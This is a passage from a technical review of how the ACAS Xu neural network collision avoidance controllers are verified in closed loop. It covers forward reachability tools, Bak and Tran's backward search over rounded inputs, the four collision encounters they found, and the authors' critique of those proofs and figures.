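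The models should be identical, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from small differences in how the tools solve or implement the equations of motion. Near a boundary between advisories, a tiny numerical difference can change the advisory and make the trajectories separate. Neither trajectory is dangerous here. But the sets from nnenum evidently do not contain every trajectory that the other implementation produces, so its results are better described as very thorough numerical evidence than as strict proofs. An analysis that enclosed its numerical errors would have kept both advisories at such a boundary.

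Clavière and colleagues analyzed the networks at one fixed pair of speeds, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did so at ten pairs. These are only a few points in the range of speeds that the networks accept, and Bak and Tran later found collisions at other speeds.

### Later work on forward analysis

Clavière's group turned its method into a tool called SAMBA. *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues, 2022) compared SAMBA with NNV and with VENMAS, an exact tool based on mixed-integer linear programming. The 225 test problems came from ACAS Xu, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and a vertical collision avoidance system. Each problem combined a starting state, an uncertainty around it and a time horizon, and 97.3 per cent of them were solved by at least one tool.

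VENMAS requires linear motion, so it could not handle ACAS Xu, and it scaled badly to long horizons on the vertical system. Whether NNV or SAMBA did better depended on the problem. NNV did better on the vertical system because its tighter sets avoided a combinatorial explosion of branches. This supports the view that precision can save time when the controller switches between advisories, since every unreachable state in a set may add a branch to the analysis.

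NNV spent 95 per cent of its time analysing the motion of the system and 5 per cent analysing the networks. This fits with the large speed advantage of nnenum, which replaces the nonlinear analysis of the motion with local linear approximations. In closed-loop analysis of networks this small, the motion evidently takes most of the computing time, although most research on verification tools has focused on the neural networks.

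Clavière also used the original controller to compensate for errors in the networks. The announcement of his doctoral defence, ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023), describes a tool that checks whether the networks approximate the original ACAS Xu controller correctly, and a hybrid controller that combines the networks with the original. The hybrid is meant to need less memory than the original while still behaving safely.

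*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, University of Illinois) combines nnenum with Verse, a library for analysing several interacting agents. At each step, nnenum finds the possible advisories, and Verse computes where the aircraft can go under each. Verse can handle uncertain motion and more than one decision-making aircraft, which the earlier studies left out. However, it estimates from simulations how far nearby trajectories can drift apart, so its bounds are correct only with high probability. DynIBEX gives bounds that always hold, and such bounds are available for equations as simple as those of a Dubins aircraft.

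## Bak and Tran's backward search from collision states (2022)

The forward analyses of the original networks each covered a few pairs of speeds and a limited set of starting positions. Bak and Tran set out to cover every speed and every direction of approach at once. They changed the controller to round the state of the aircraft to a grid before running a network, so they could analyze the system by running the networks, without reasoning about their internal computations. They also searched backwards in time from every possible NMAC for an encounter that could have led to it.

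Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, a straight-flying intruder, and straight flight under COC. They accept that a real system has to cope with worse conditions, but argue that a safe system should at least be safe under these.

### Rounding instead of analysing the network

The rounding idea comes from Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. They put a rounding function $q$ in front of a network $f$, which gives a new controller

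$$f^q(x) = f(q(x)).$$

Since $q$ has finitely many possible outputs, one can check any open-loop property by running the network on each of them. Jia and Rinard could not get the training data for the original networks, so they trained two networks on tables from a modified HorizontalCAS. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 860,672 points.

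| | 5 hidden layers of 50 neurons | 7 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on the entire grid | 0.38 s | 0.87 s |
| Checking one property with the verifier ReluVal | 0.62 s | 171 s |

The computation needed to run a network grows only in proportion to its size, while the computation needed to analyse it can grow exponentially. The check does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for any type of network and for controllers that are not networks. It also avoids errors from modelling the network's floating-point arithmetic, provided that it runs the same code as the aircraft.

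The number of inputs limits the approach. A grid with $k$ values for each of $n$ inputs has $k^n$ points, which is manageable for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. A controller that takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, images to try.

Jia and Rinard rounded the network's inputs, which are a distance, two angles and two speeds. Bak and Tran instead rounded the state: the differences in $x$ and $y$ between the aircraft, the ownship's heading and the two speeds. This suits a closed-loop analysis better, because a range of distances and bearings is a curved wedge, while a range of $x$ and $y$ is a rectangle. All states in a grid cell receive the same advisory, so boundaries between advisories can only run along the edges of cells. Rounding therefore removes a problem in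 the forward analyses, where sets straddled boundaries whose locations were unknown.

The drawback is that rounding the inputs changes the controller. Bak and Tran's first grid has steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, so the position the network receives can be off by up to 354 ft, half the diagonal of a cell. This error changes the bearing by up to 2 degrees at a distance of 10,000 ft and by up to about 20 degrees at 1,000 ft. Jia and Rinard had reason to think their rounding was harmless, because their grid includes the points of the score table and rounding to the nearest table entry had worked well in earlier simulations. This reason does not apply to Bak and Tran's grid, which has different points.

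### An exact step backwards

Bak and Tran use the linear form of the motion, with the two components of velocity in place of the heading. If $c$ is the ownship's turn rate between two advisories, in radians per second, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\v_x\\v_y\end{pmatrix} = A_c\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\v_x\\v_y\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_c=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&-c\\0&0&c&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

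The intruder obeys the same equations with $c = 0$, so the full state has eight variables. To get the state one second later, one multiplies by the matrix exponential $e^{A_c}$. To get the state one second *earlier*, one multiplies by its inverse:

$$e^{-A_c}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-\frac{\sin c}{c}&-\frac{1-\cos c}{c}\\[1mm]0&1&\frac{1-\cos c}{c}&-\frac{\sin c}{c}\\[1mm]0&0&\cos c&\sin c\\0&0&-\sin c&\cos c\end{pmatrix}.$$

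For straight flight, the two fractions take their limits of 1 and 0. For each advisory, every matrix entry is a fixed number. Applying the matrix to a star set (which Bak and Tran call an $\mathcal{AH}$-polytope) gives another star set, which contains exactly the states from which the advisory leads into the first set.

For example, suppose the intruder is at the origin and flying east at 600 ft/s. The ownship is 300 ft north, flying north at 200 ft/s, and has been in a strong left turn for the last second. One second earlier, the intruder was at $(-600, 0)$. The ownship was at about $(-5, 100)$ and pointing 3 degrees right of north, so the aircraft were 603 ft apart.

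Because the heading step is 1.5 degrees, a weak turn moves each heading range exactly onto the next one, and a strong turn moves it exactly two ranges along. Bak and Tran do not comment on this, but it avoids the growing heading uncertainty that weakened the HorizontalCAS analysis. The speeds are also constant, so only the positions spread over several cells.

One small approximation remains because a star set cannot have curved sides. A range of speeds and headings forms a piece of a ring in the $v_x$-$v_y$ plane, so Bak and Tran enclose it in a pentagon. For a heading range of 1.5 degrees, the pentagon includes speeds outside the intended range by at most about 0.1 ft/s.

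### The search

The networks depend only on the relative position and heading, so Bak and Tran could assume that at the moment of the NMAC the intruder is at the origin and flying due east. They then divided all the NMAC states into partitions:

- 4 squares of 500 ft, which cover the NMAC circle
- 11 ranges of ownship speed, from 100 to 1,200 ft/s
- 12 ranges of intruder speed, from 0 to 1,200 ft/s
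- 240 ranges of ownship heading
- 5 advisories that the ownship may have been following
- 2 vertical cases: either $\tau$ has been zero throughout, or it has been falling by one every second

This makes

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

partitions. For each one, the search repeats the following steps.

1. Move the set back one second under the advisory that the ownship was following. Call the result $P$.
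2. If $\tau$ has been falling, add one second to it.
3. List all the grid cells that $P$ touches. Linear programming gives a box around $P$, and a further check removes the cells in the box that $P$ misses.
4. Choose one of the five advisories that may have come before. Together with $\tau$, it determines which network ran at that moment. Run this network once for each cell on the list.
5. Keep the cells in which the network issues the advisory that the ownship was following. In the other cells, the ownship would have done something else.
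6. If a cell that passes this test lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, stop. The encounter could have begun there, so the rounded system is unsafe.
7. If all the cells passed, go back to step 1 with the whole of $P$. If only some passed, cut $P$ along the grid and go back to step 1 with each remaining piece.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for the other four earlier advisories.

A branch of the search ends when no cells remain, and the partition is safe when all its branches have ended this way.

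In the example above, the intruder was 595 ft west and 100 ft south of the ownship one second before the NMAC. The controller rounds this to 750 ft west and 250 ft south, the centre of the cell. The search runs all five networks for $\tau = 0$ on the rounded state. If none of them advises strong left, this NMAC could not have been reached under the rounded controller. If only the network for a previous weak left advises strong left, the search goes back another second, now under a weak left turn.

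Searching backward from the collisions takes much less computation than checking every state, because it only visits states that might lead to an NMAC. The first grid has about 1.5 billion rounded states within 60,760 ft, so running all five networks on each would take more than seven billion runs for $\tau = 0$ alone. The backward search is also easy to run in parallel because the partitions are independent.

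To compare with HorizontalCAS, Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 ft/s and used a position step of 250 ft. The circle then needs 16 squares, and there are 38,400 partitions. The search proved them all safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two CPU-hours at most. The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 CPU-hours for smaller networks, although it applies to the networks without rounding.

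### The soundness theorem

Bak and Tran's first theorem is that if the search finds every partition safe, the rounded system is safe. Suppose, for contradiction, that the rounded system can get from a starting state $s_1$ to an NMAC state $s_n$. The partitions cover all NMAC states, so $s_n$ is in one of them. The state before it, $s_{n-1}$, must be in the set $P$ that the search computes from that partition, and therefore in one of the listed cells. On that cell, the corresponding network issues the advisory that took the aircraft to $s_n$, so the search keeps the cell. The same applies to $s_{n-2}$ and so on, back to $s_1$, where the search would have stopped and reported the system unsafe.

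The argument is correct, but its definitions leave out some encounters. Bak and Tran check for an NMAC only once per second, so a fast intruder could pass through the NMAC circle between checks. They note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

The vertical cases have a gap too. In one, the aircraft are level for the whole encounter. In the other, $\tau$ falls steadily and the NMAC happens in the same second that $\tau$ reaches zero. Neither case includes an encounter in which the aircraft become level while they are still, say, 5,000 ft apart and collide some seconds later. The HorizontalCAS proof covers such encounters because it continues after $\tau$ reaches zero.

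The theorem also requires every encounter to begin beyond 60,760 ft, so it does not cover an intruder that the ownship first detects at 8,000 ft, as in the analysis by Clavière and colleagues. The backward search might also never end. If two aircraft fly side by side at the same speed and the network advises COC, their relative state was the same one second earlier, and one second before that. Bak and Tran mention such endless histories as a theoretical possibility but did not see any.

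Bak and Tran also say that their method avoids the floating-point problems of network verifiers. This is true of the networks, which the search simply runs. But the search also uses linear programming to decide which cells a set touches, and solvers normally do this in floating-point arithmetic, so the search could in principle miss a cell that a set barely touches.

### Refining the grid

When the search reaches a starting state, it has found a collision under the rounded controller. To check whether the aircraft also collide under the original networks, Bak and Tran pick a point well inside the set of starting states and simulate the encounter from there without rounding. If the simulation ends in an NMAC, it is a real counterexample. If not, they halve one of the three grid steps, taking each in turn, and search again.

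Their second theorem is that this loop always ends, either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a collision of the original one. The main part of the proof concerns systems that are *robustly unsafe*. This means that there is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in an NMAC. If the turn rates in this sequence are $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the whole encounter is a single linear map,

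$$M = e^{A_{c_n}} \cdots e^{A_{c_2}}\, e^{A_{c_1}}.$$

Every factor of $M$ is invertible, so $M$ is invertible and maps the ball to an ellipsoid of NMAC states with positive volume. Once the partitions are small enough, at least one fits inside the ellipsoid. Tracing that partition backward leads into the ball, and every point in the ball leads to a real collision.

Two steps are missing here. First, the rounded controller has to issue the same sequence of advisories as the original. On a fine enough grid it will, at least for most of the ball, because the networks are continuous, so an advisory with strictly the lowest score at a state also has the lowest score at any grid point close enough to that state. Second, an NMAC state can have several histories, since different sequences of advisories may lead to it. The search stops at the first history it finds, which may exist only under the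 rounded controller. Replaying every history of the partition should fix this.

For systems that are unsafe but not robustly so, Bak and Tran rely on the finite precision of computers. The networks use 32-bit numbers, so after enough halvings of the grid spacing, the rounded state is as precise as the original, and the rounded and original systems behave the same. This argument is much weaker, partly because it replaces the equations of motion with one particular computer simulation of them. It also requires a very fine grid. Near 60,000 ft, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $1/256$ ft apart. Reaching that spacing from 500 ft takes 17 halvings, which multiplies the number of cells by $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, for the two position coordinates alone. Bak and Tran call this case less practical, and point out that a search for counterexamples can limit refinement to the regions that looked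 unsafe on the previous grid.

A safety proof from this method applies only to the networks with rounding, on one particular grid. Aircraft using the original networks may still collide, because rounding a state near the edge of a region can change the advice it receives. The loop could even end on the first grid with a proof for the rounded controller and miss a collision under the original one. A counterexample does apply to the original networks, because Bak and Tran replay it on them. The method is therefore much better suited to finding faults in the original networks than to proving them safe, and it did find collisions.

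A proof for the rounded controller would still be useful if the aircraft used that controller. Bak and Tran suggest that using it could be attractive for certification, since it behaves like a large lookup table.

### Later work on rounding and backward search

Sheikhi and Bak turned the closed-loop problem into a benchmark in 2023. That year, Bak also began a five-year project on rounding, with $549,253 from the US National Science Foundation. According to *CAREER*, the project page at Stony Brook University, the project aims to prove properties of whole systems and develop better ways to round and repair controllers. Rounding to a coarser grid makes a controller easier to verify but moves it further from the original.

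Another aim of the project is to find a better way to represent sets. Star sets are convex, so when the network gives the wrong advisory in one of nine cells, the search has to continue with separate pieces. Bak and Tran's algorithm makes eight pieces, although three would be enough in the case they illustrate. In a poster also titled *CAREER*, Bak proposes *linear constraint decision diagrams*, which can represent a set with holes or notches as a single object. Simplifying these diagrams is an open problem. For example, the union of the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 3 to 5 needs only two constraints, $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 5$, but the standard reduction leaves three.

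Other researchers have searched backwards without rounding, so their proofs apply to the network itself. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) deals with *backprojection sets*, the states from which a given network drives the system into a target region. If no starting state is in the backprojection sets of the unsafe region, the system is safe. Many inputs give the same output, so one cannot run a network in reverse. Bak and Tran instead list the candidate cells and run the network forwards on each.

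In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) express the network and the motion as a mixed-integer linear program. They then compute the smallest and largest values of each state variable among the states that could reach the target in one step. The resulting box is very loose at first, because the calculation has to allow for every state in the operating domain. They therefore repeat the calculation with the box as the new domain until the box stops shrinking much.

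Backward steps usually take more computation than forward steps, so Akinwande and colleagues combine the two and do at least three quarters of the steps forwards. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe region and the last of them does not overlap any of the backward sets. They went back five steps when they tested the backward part alone on a cart, a car and an aircraft's attitude control. They did not test ACAS Xu, which would need far more steps because an intruder 60,760 ft away takes at least 25 seconds to arrive. ACAS Xu also switches between networks, unlike the systems in their study.

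Bak's group has also studied controllers that act continuously instead of once per second. Faster controllers usually perform better but are harder to verify, because each extra step adds over-approximation. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) adapt the cell method. They replace the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin, and search the resulting graph of cells forwards and backwards. This method over-approximates, unlike Bak and Tran's search. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images of 8 by 16 pixels. A second network generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two variables for changes in the surroundings, which reduces the number of inputs from 128 to four.

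Rounding in the controller's arithmetic can affect safety, as can rounding to a grid. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, study how to guarantee safe control over unlimited time when the controller computes with finite precision.

### Exact encodings of the tables

A lookup table is already a rounded controller, because the system uses the entry nearest to the current state. Neural networks would be unnecessary if the table were small enough to store on the aircraft. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed the horizontal ACAS Xu tables enough to do this. The five tables, one for each previous advisory, have nearly 90 million states each.

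A binary decision diagram computes an answer through a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single bits, and stores any repeated part of the sequence only once. Boniol and colleagues wrote each state as 30 bits, in a code where neighbouring grid values differ in a single bit. Nearby states usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram are identical. This reduced each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory. For one table, a better order of tests cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

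Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table advises COC, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it advises a turn. The networks come from an early prototype, so some of this disagreement may reflect changes to the tables rather than errors in training. Four of the ten open-loop properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks fail for at least one of the tables.

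Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same goal, but guarantee agreement with the table only at the grid points. They point out that an earlier version used network verifiers to establish agreement over whole regions. A controller that rounded its inputs to the grid would not need agreement beyond the grid points.

Neither study follows the aircraft from one advisory to the next. In principle, Bak and Tran's search could run on the decision diagrams, since it uses only the advisory that the controller issues in each cell. But the cells of the tables are ranges of distance and bearing, so their sides are curved, and cutting a star set along them would no longer be exact. The diagrams also leave out the scores. When there are several intruders, the real system combines the scores for all of them before it chooses an advisory.

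## The collisions found in 2022 and the speeds at which safety was proved

On its first, coarse grid, the backward search covered every speed that the original networks accept. It usually found a collision under the rounded controller in less than a minute. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu NNCS is Unsafe*, replayed such encounters without rounding, and the aircraft collided under the original networks too. ("NNCS" stands for neural network control system.)

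Searches over narrower speed ranges found further collisions, and Bak and Tran print four encounters second by second. All four occur under the ideal conditions assumed in the search. The values in the column for straight flight can be calculated from the printed starting states.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Distance at the first turn (ft) | Closest distance if neither aircraft turns | Distance at the end of the trace (ft) |
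|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ownship, level flight | 140.4 | 1,113.2 | 59,661 | 490 ft | 309.3 |
| Tail chase, level flight | 114.3 | 1,100.3 | 54,540 | 4,260 ft | 253.5 |
| Fast ownship, $\tau$ falling from 75 s | 964.1 | 1,198.4 | 53,264 | 56,000 ft once $\tau = 0$ | 498.5 |
| Slow intruder, level flight | 110.8 | 390.1 | 35,436 | 75 ft | 470.9 |

### The tail chase

Bak and Tran call the tail chase "particularly concerning" because the system causes the collision. The intruder starts behind the ownship and slightly to its left, on a heading 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's ($\rho = 61{,}462$ ft, $\theta = 2.8797$ rad, $\psi = -0.2974$ rad).

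With $x$ along the ownship's nose and $y$ to its left, the intruder's position and its velocity relative to the ownship are

$$\mathbf r = \rho\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) \approx (-59{,}367,\; 15{,}910) \text{ ft},$$

$$\mathbf v = v_{\text{int}}(\cos\psi, \sin\psi) - (v_{\text{own}}, 0) \approx (938,\; -322) \text{ ft/s}.$$

If neither aircraft turns, the time and distance of closest approach are

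$$t = -\frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf v}{|\mathbf v|^2} \approx 62 \text{ s}, \qquad d = \frac{|r_x v_y - r_y v_x|}{|\mathbf v|} \approx 4{,}260 \text{ ft}.$$

The intruder would cross about 13,100 ft behind the ownship and then overtake it on the right. The ownship starts about 2,180 ft to the left of the intruder's track and is moving away from that track at 33 ft/s, so it only has to hold its course to avoid a collision.

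The networks advise COC for seven seconds and then a weak right turn. The intruder is still on the left then, so the ownship turns away from the intruder but towards the intruder's track. Ten seconds later the intruder is directly behind. If the ownship stopped turning at this point, it would still have about 2,800 ft of separation. Instead, the networks advise right turns for another 44 seconds. The ownship turns through 88.5 degrees in all, crosses back into the intruder's path, and is 253.5 ft from the intruder 61 seconds after the start.

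Bak and Tran use this case to criticise the usual measure of a collision avoidance system, which compares the number of NMACs in a large set of simulations with and without the system. A system can do very well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### The slow ownship

In this encounter, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still collide. The intruder approaches from 63 degrees to the left. The ownship turns right, mostly at the weak rate, and is 309 ft from the intruder after 58 seconds.

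Bak and Tran suggest that the ownship is too slow to get out of the way in time, and that networks trained for distances beyond 60,760 ft could advise a turn earlier. They also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, since COC leaves a real operator free to manoeuvre. They offer both remedies tentatively and tested neither.

The geometry suggests a different cause, the direction of the turn. When the turn begins, the aircraft would still be 51 seconds from their closest approach if both flew straight. A strong turn moves an aircraft flying at 140 ft/s 500 ft sideways in about 12 seconds, so there is plenty of time. The ownship starts about 6,470 ft from the intruder's track. A steady weak left turn, begun at the same moment, would have brought it at most 3,730 ft closer to the track, so the intruder would have passed at least 2,700 ft away. The right turn instead carries the ownship onto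 the track and leaves it flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, which is eight times as fast.

A "do not turn" advisory would not have prevented an NMAC here. In straight flight, the ownship crosses the intruder's track just before the intruder arrives, and the aircraft pass about 490 ft apart. Unlike in the tail chase, the aircraft were already on course for an NMAC, though only narrowly, and the advisories failed to prevent it.

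### The fast ownship

Bak and Tran found the fast-ownship case when they limited the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s and refined the grid until a collision also occurred without rounding. In this case, the aircraft are at different altitudes, and $\tau$ falls from 75 seconds to zero.

The system also causes this collision. If both aircraft flew straight, they would pass about 4,740 ft apart after 39 seconds, while they still had vertical separation. By the time they reached the same altitude, they would be about 56,000 ft apart horizontally. But the networks advise a weak right turn for 63 seconds and then a strong right turn for seven. This puts the ownship on roughly the intruder's heading, so the intruder overtakes it slowly and is still close when $\tau$ reaches zero.

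The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart at that moment, 1.5 ft inside the NMAC limit. The distance is growing by about 250 ft per second, so the horizontal and vertical conditions hold at the same time for less than a hundredth of a second. The counterexample is valid under the definition but marginal.

Bak and Tran judge from the picture of the trajectory that the ownship could have avoided the collision if it had not kept turning right in the last few seconds. The numbers in the trace support this, since the aircraft would have been about 830 ft apart at $\tau = 0$ if the ownship had flown straight for the final seven seconds.

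### Which network runs at which $\tau$

The 45 networks cover nine values of $\tau$. Bak and Tran give the sixth value as 50 seconds, which may be an error. Sheikhi and Bak give it as 40, as does MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, in its documentation for the same networks.

The trace suggests that the 50 is more than a misprint. The controller uses the network whose $\tau$ value is nearest to the current one, so it changes networks halfway between two values, and the trace shows it taking the lower value in a tie. With 50 in the list, the changes around the sixth network should come at

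$$\frac{60+50}{2} = 55 \text{ s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50+20}{2} = 35 \text{ s},$$

and this is where the trace has them. With 40 in the list, they would come at 50 and 30 seconds. The simulation therefore ran the wrong network for ten of the 75 seconds: the sixth instead of the seventh while $\tau$ fell from 55 to 51, and the fifth instead of the sixth while it fell from 35 to 31.

The collision still occurs if the correct networks also advise weak right at all ten of those steps. They probably do, because the advisory is weak right throughout that part of the encounter, the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, and the seventh network had advised weak right at all 14 steps before the first change. Confirming this would require running the correct networks on those ten states. A single different advisory would change the ownship's heading for at least a second, and the 1.5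 ft margin is too small to allow for that change.

The three collisions in level flight are unaffected, because $\tau$ is zero throughout and the sixth network never runs.

### The slow intruder

Bak and Tran also restricted the intruder to low speeds while leaving the ownship's speed free. The search still found collisions, including one with an intruder at 390 ft/s.

The aircraft start on a collision course and would pass within 75 ft after 131 seconds. The networks first advise a turn when the intruder is 35,436 ft away. The advisory is weak left, away from the intruder on the right. After 86 seconds, the ownship has turned through 129 degrees and the intruder is almost directly behind it. At the next step, the advisory changes to strong right and stays there for the rest of the encounter, which ends with the aircraft 471 ft apart.

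The change happens exactly when the bearing $\theta$ passes from $-179.29$ to $179.39$ degrees. The intruder barely moves relative to the ownship, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this discontinuity the likely cause of the collision.

The reversal seems to cause the collision, since the intruder would have passed about 700 ft away if the ownship had kept up the weak left turn. It is less clear that the jump in the input explains the reversal. In the other three traces, the bearing makes the same kind of jump in the opposite direction, and the advisory does not change. A simpler possible explanation is symmetry. When the intruder is directly behind on a parallel course, left and right are equally good, so a controller without memory has to switch between them somewhere near that line. The previous advisory is meant to keep the turn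 going across the line, but it did not in this encounter. Running the network on either side of the jump with the other inputs fixed could test the two explanations.

In all four traces, the first turn is away from the side the intruder is on at the time. The later errors differ. In the tail chase and the fast-ownship case, the networks continue a right turn after the intruder has crossed to the right, when flying straight would have been safe. In the slow-intruder case, they reverse a turn they should have continued. A heavier penalty on reversals might therefore prevent the slow-intruder collision and make the others harder to avoid. The rule that Julian and Kochenderfer added to VerticalCAS, which forbids a *second* reversal, would not have helped, since the networks reverse only once.

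### The speeds with a safety proof

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran guessed that a fast enough ownship would always escape. This is plausible because, for a given turn, the ownship's sideways displacement is proportional to its speed. A strong turn takes about 13 seconds to move an ownship 500 ft sideways at 114 ft/s, but 4.4 seconds at 1,000 ft/s.

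They restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, left the intruder's speed free, and halved the grid steps for position and speed to 250 ft and 50 ft/s. This gives

$$16 \times 4 \times 24 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 3{,}686{,}400$$

partitions of the NMAC states, counted in the same way as for the first grid. The search found all of them safe in about 32 minutes on 128 virtual processors, and the slowest single partition took 63 seconds.

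Below 1,000 ft/s, the result depends on altitude. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded controller is safe in level flight but allows a collision when $\tau$ falls from 75 seconds, though the doubt about the networks may overturn the collision result. In the level-flight collisions that Bak and Tran report, the fastest ownship was flying at 881.6 ft/s. They do not say whether level flight is safe between that speed and 950 ft/s.

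The proof is for the networks with rounding, so the original networks might still cause a collision at these speeds. The half of the proof about aircraft at different altitudes presumably also relies on the list of $\tau$ values that includes 50. If so, that half holds only for a controller that switches networks at those times.

The proof also checks the separation only once a second. At the highest closing speed, 2,400 ft/s, the intruder crosses the NMAC circle in 0.42 seconds, so an NMAC can begin and end between two checks. The proof partly closes this gap by covering every starting state beyond 60,760 ft. If an NMAC occurs halfway between two checks, the same encounter started half a second later along the same straight paths has a check at that moment. The search would find the collision if the networks issued the same advisories at the corresponding points. But the controller samples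 the later-starting encounter at different points, so a turn may begin half a second earlier or later. At 1,200 ft/s, half a second of strong turning changes the heading by 1.5 degrees, which shifts the path by about 630 ft over the next 20 seconds. The search could therefore miss a collision that occurs only with one timing of the samples.

A stricter version could search backwards from a larger circle. The distance between the aircraft can change by at most 1,200 ft in half a second, so a separation of 1,700 ft at every check would rule out an NMAC in between. A circle of that size needs up to 196 squares instead of 16, so the search would take about six and a half hours if each partition took as long as before. The search might fail to prove safety even if the system is safe, since the networks aren't required to keep aircraft 1,700 ft apart. Enlarging the sets only by the distance the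 aircraft can cover between checks would be more precise.

### Would simulation have found the collisions?

Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of random encounters for level flight and 100 with $\tau$ falling, each batch containing 1.5 million encounters, under the same ideal conditions. The aircraft started between 60,760 and 63,160 ft apart, with the bearing, heading and speeds drawn uniformly from their full ranges. When $\tau$ was falling, its initial value was between 25 and 160 seconds.

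| | Level flight | $\tau$ falling |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Mean ownship speed in the collisions | 133.4 ft/s | 175.4 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision from the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Simulation therefore quickly shows that the networks are unsafe in level flight, where about one run in 88,000 ended in a collision. Sheikhi and Bak later found a similar rate, eight in a million. With $\tau$ falling, there were only about seven collisions in 150 million runs, because the aircraft have to be close at the second they reach the same altitude. The backward search's main advantage is that it finds collisions at speeds where they are too rare for random sampling. This mattered for the safety proof, because someone relying on the simulations might have concluded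 that an ownship faster than 500 ft/s was safe.

Two details in this part of the paper are wrong. One sentence describes the typical collision in level flight as having a slow intruder and a fast ownship, but the mean speeds are 997.8 ft/s for the intruder and 133.4 ft/s for the ownship. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 147.5 ft/s and a minimum of 927.6 ft/s for the intruder speeds. Speeds between 927.6 and 1,200 ft/s with a mean of 997.8 cannot have a standard deviation above about 119, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The minimum matters most because Bak and Tran contrast it with the 390 ft/s intruder that their own search found.

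The simulations also indicate how well the networks work. Since the bearing is uniform, two aircraft in straight flight have a chance of $\arcsin(500/\rho)/\pi$, or about 0.26 per cent, of passing within 500 ft of each other. Without the networks, 1.5 million runs would therefore produce about 3,850 NMACs, or somewhat fewer with one check per second. With the networks in control there were 17, which the networks either caused or failed to prevent. The networks thus prevent well over 99 per cent of NMACs in level flight, at least under ideal conditions.

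### The comparison with HorizontalCAS

Bak and Tran compare the 60.6 seconds their search took at the HorizontalCAS speeds with the 227 CPU-hours of the HorizontalCAS proof, and point out that HorizontalCAS has a shorter range and smaller networks. The 60.6 seconds is elapsed time on 128 virtual processors, which is at most 2.2 CPU-hours, so the proof took about 100 times as much processor time as the search. Without this conversion, the factor would appear to be about 13,500.

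The HorizontalCAS proof is also the stronger of the two. It needs no rounding, covers aircraft that level off before they meet, and leaves enough separation to rule out an NMAC between steps. The search excludes only separations below 500 ft at the checks, and at these speeds two aircraft 500 ft apart at successive checks could come within about 460 ft of each other in between.

Most of the remaining saving probably comes from rounding rather than from searching backwards. The 227 CPU-hours went into queries to a network verifier. If HorizontalCAS also rounded its inputs, running each network once per cell would replace those queries, for a total of about three billion runs. These would take about 22 minutes at the speed Jia and Rinard measured for a larger network. A fairer test of the backward search would compare it with the cell method on the same rounded controller.

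The search has a clearer advantage in finding collisions, because the cell method's reachable set may include NMAC cells that no real encounter would reach.

### The prototype and the real system

Bak and Tran published the study at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in May 2022, and they specified in the title that the unsafe system was the neural network compression of an *early prototype*. The four collisions therefore do not show that an aircraft with a certified version of ACAS Xu would collide in the same encounters.

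The bad turns in these collisions could come from the prototype's score table, which the networks imitate, from errors in training, or from both. Bak and Tran report no replay of the encounters with that table, so the collisions do not show that the table itself is unsafe. Anyone with the right version of the table could run such a replay with little effort. Training errors are a plausible cause because Boniol and colleagues found that the networks and the horizontal tables often disagree about turns, but the networks may have learned from different tables.

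The collisions also do not contradict the earlier proofs for the original networks, because those proofs cover other speeds. But the collisions show that one can infer little from those proofs about the rest of the operating range.

The developers of the networks do not appear to have published a reply. Bak and Tran presented the work at a 2022 workshop on formal verification at ICML, a machine learning conference. A 2024 poster for Bak's project at Stony Brook University still uses two of the unsafe trajectories to motivate research on rounding.

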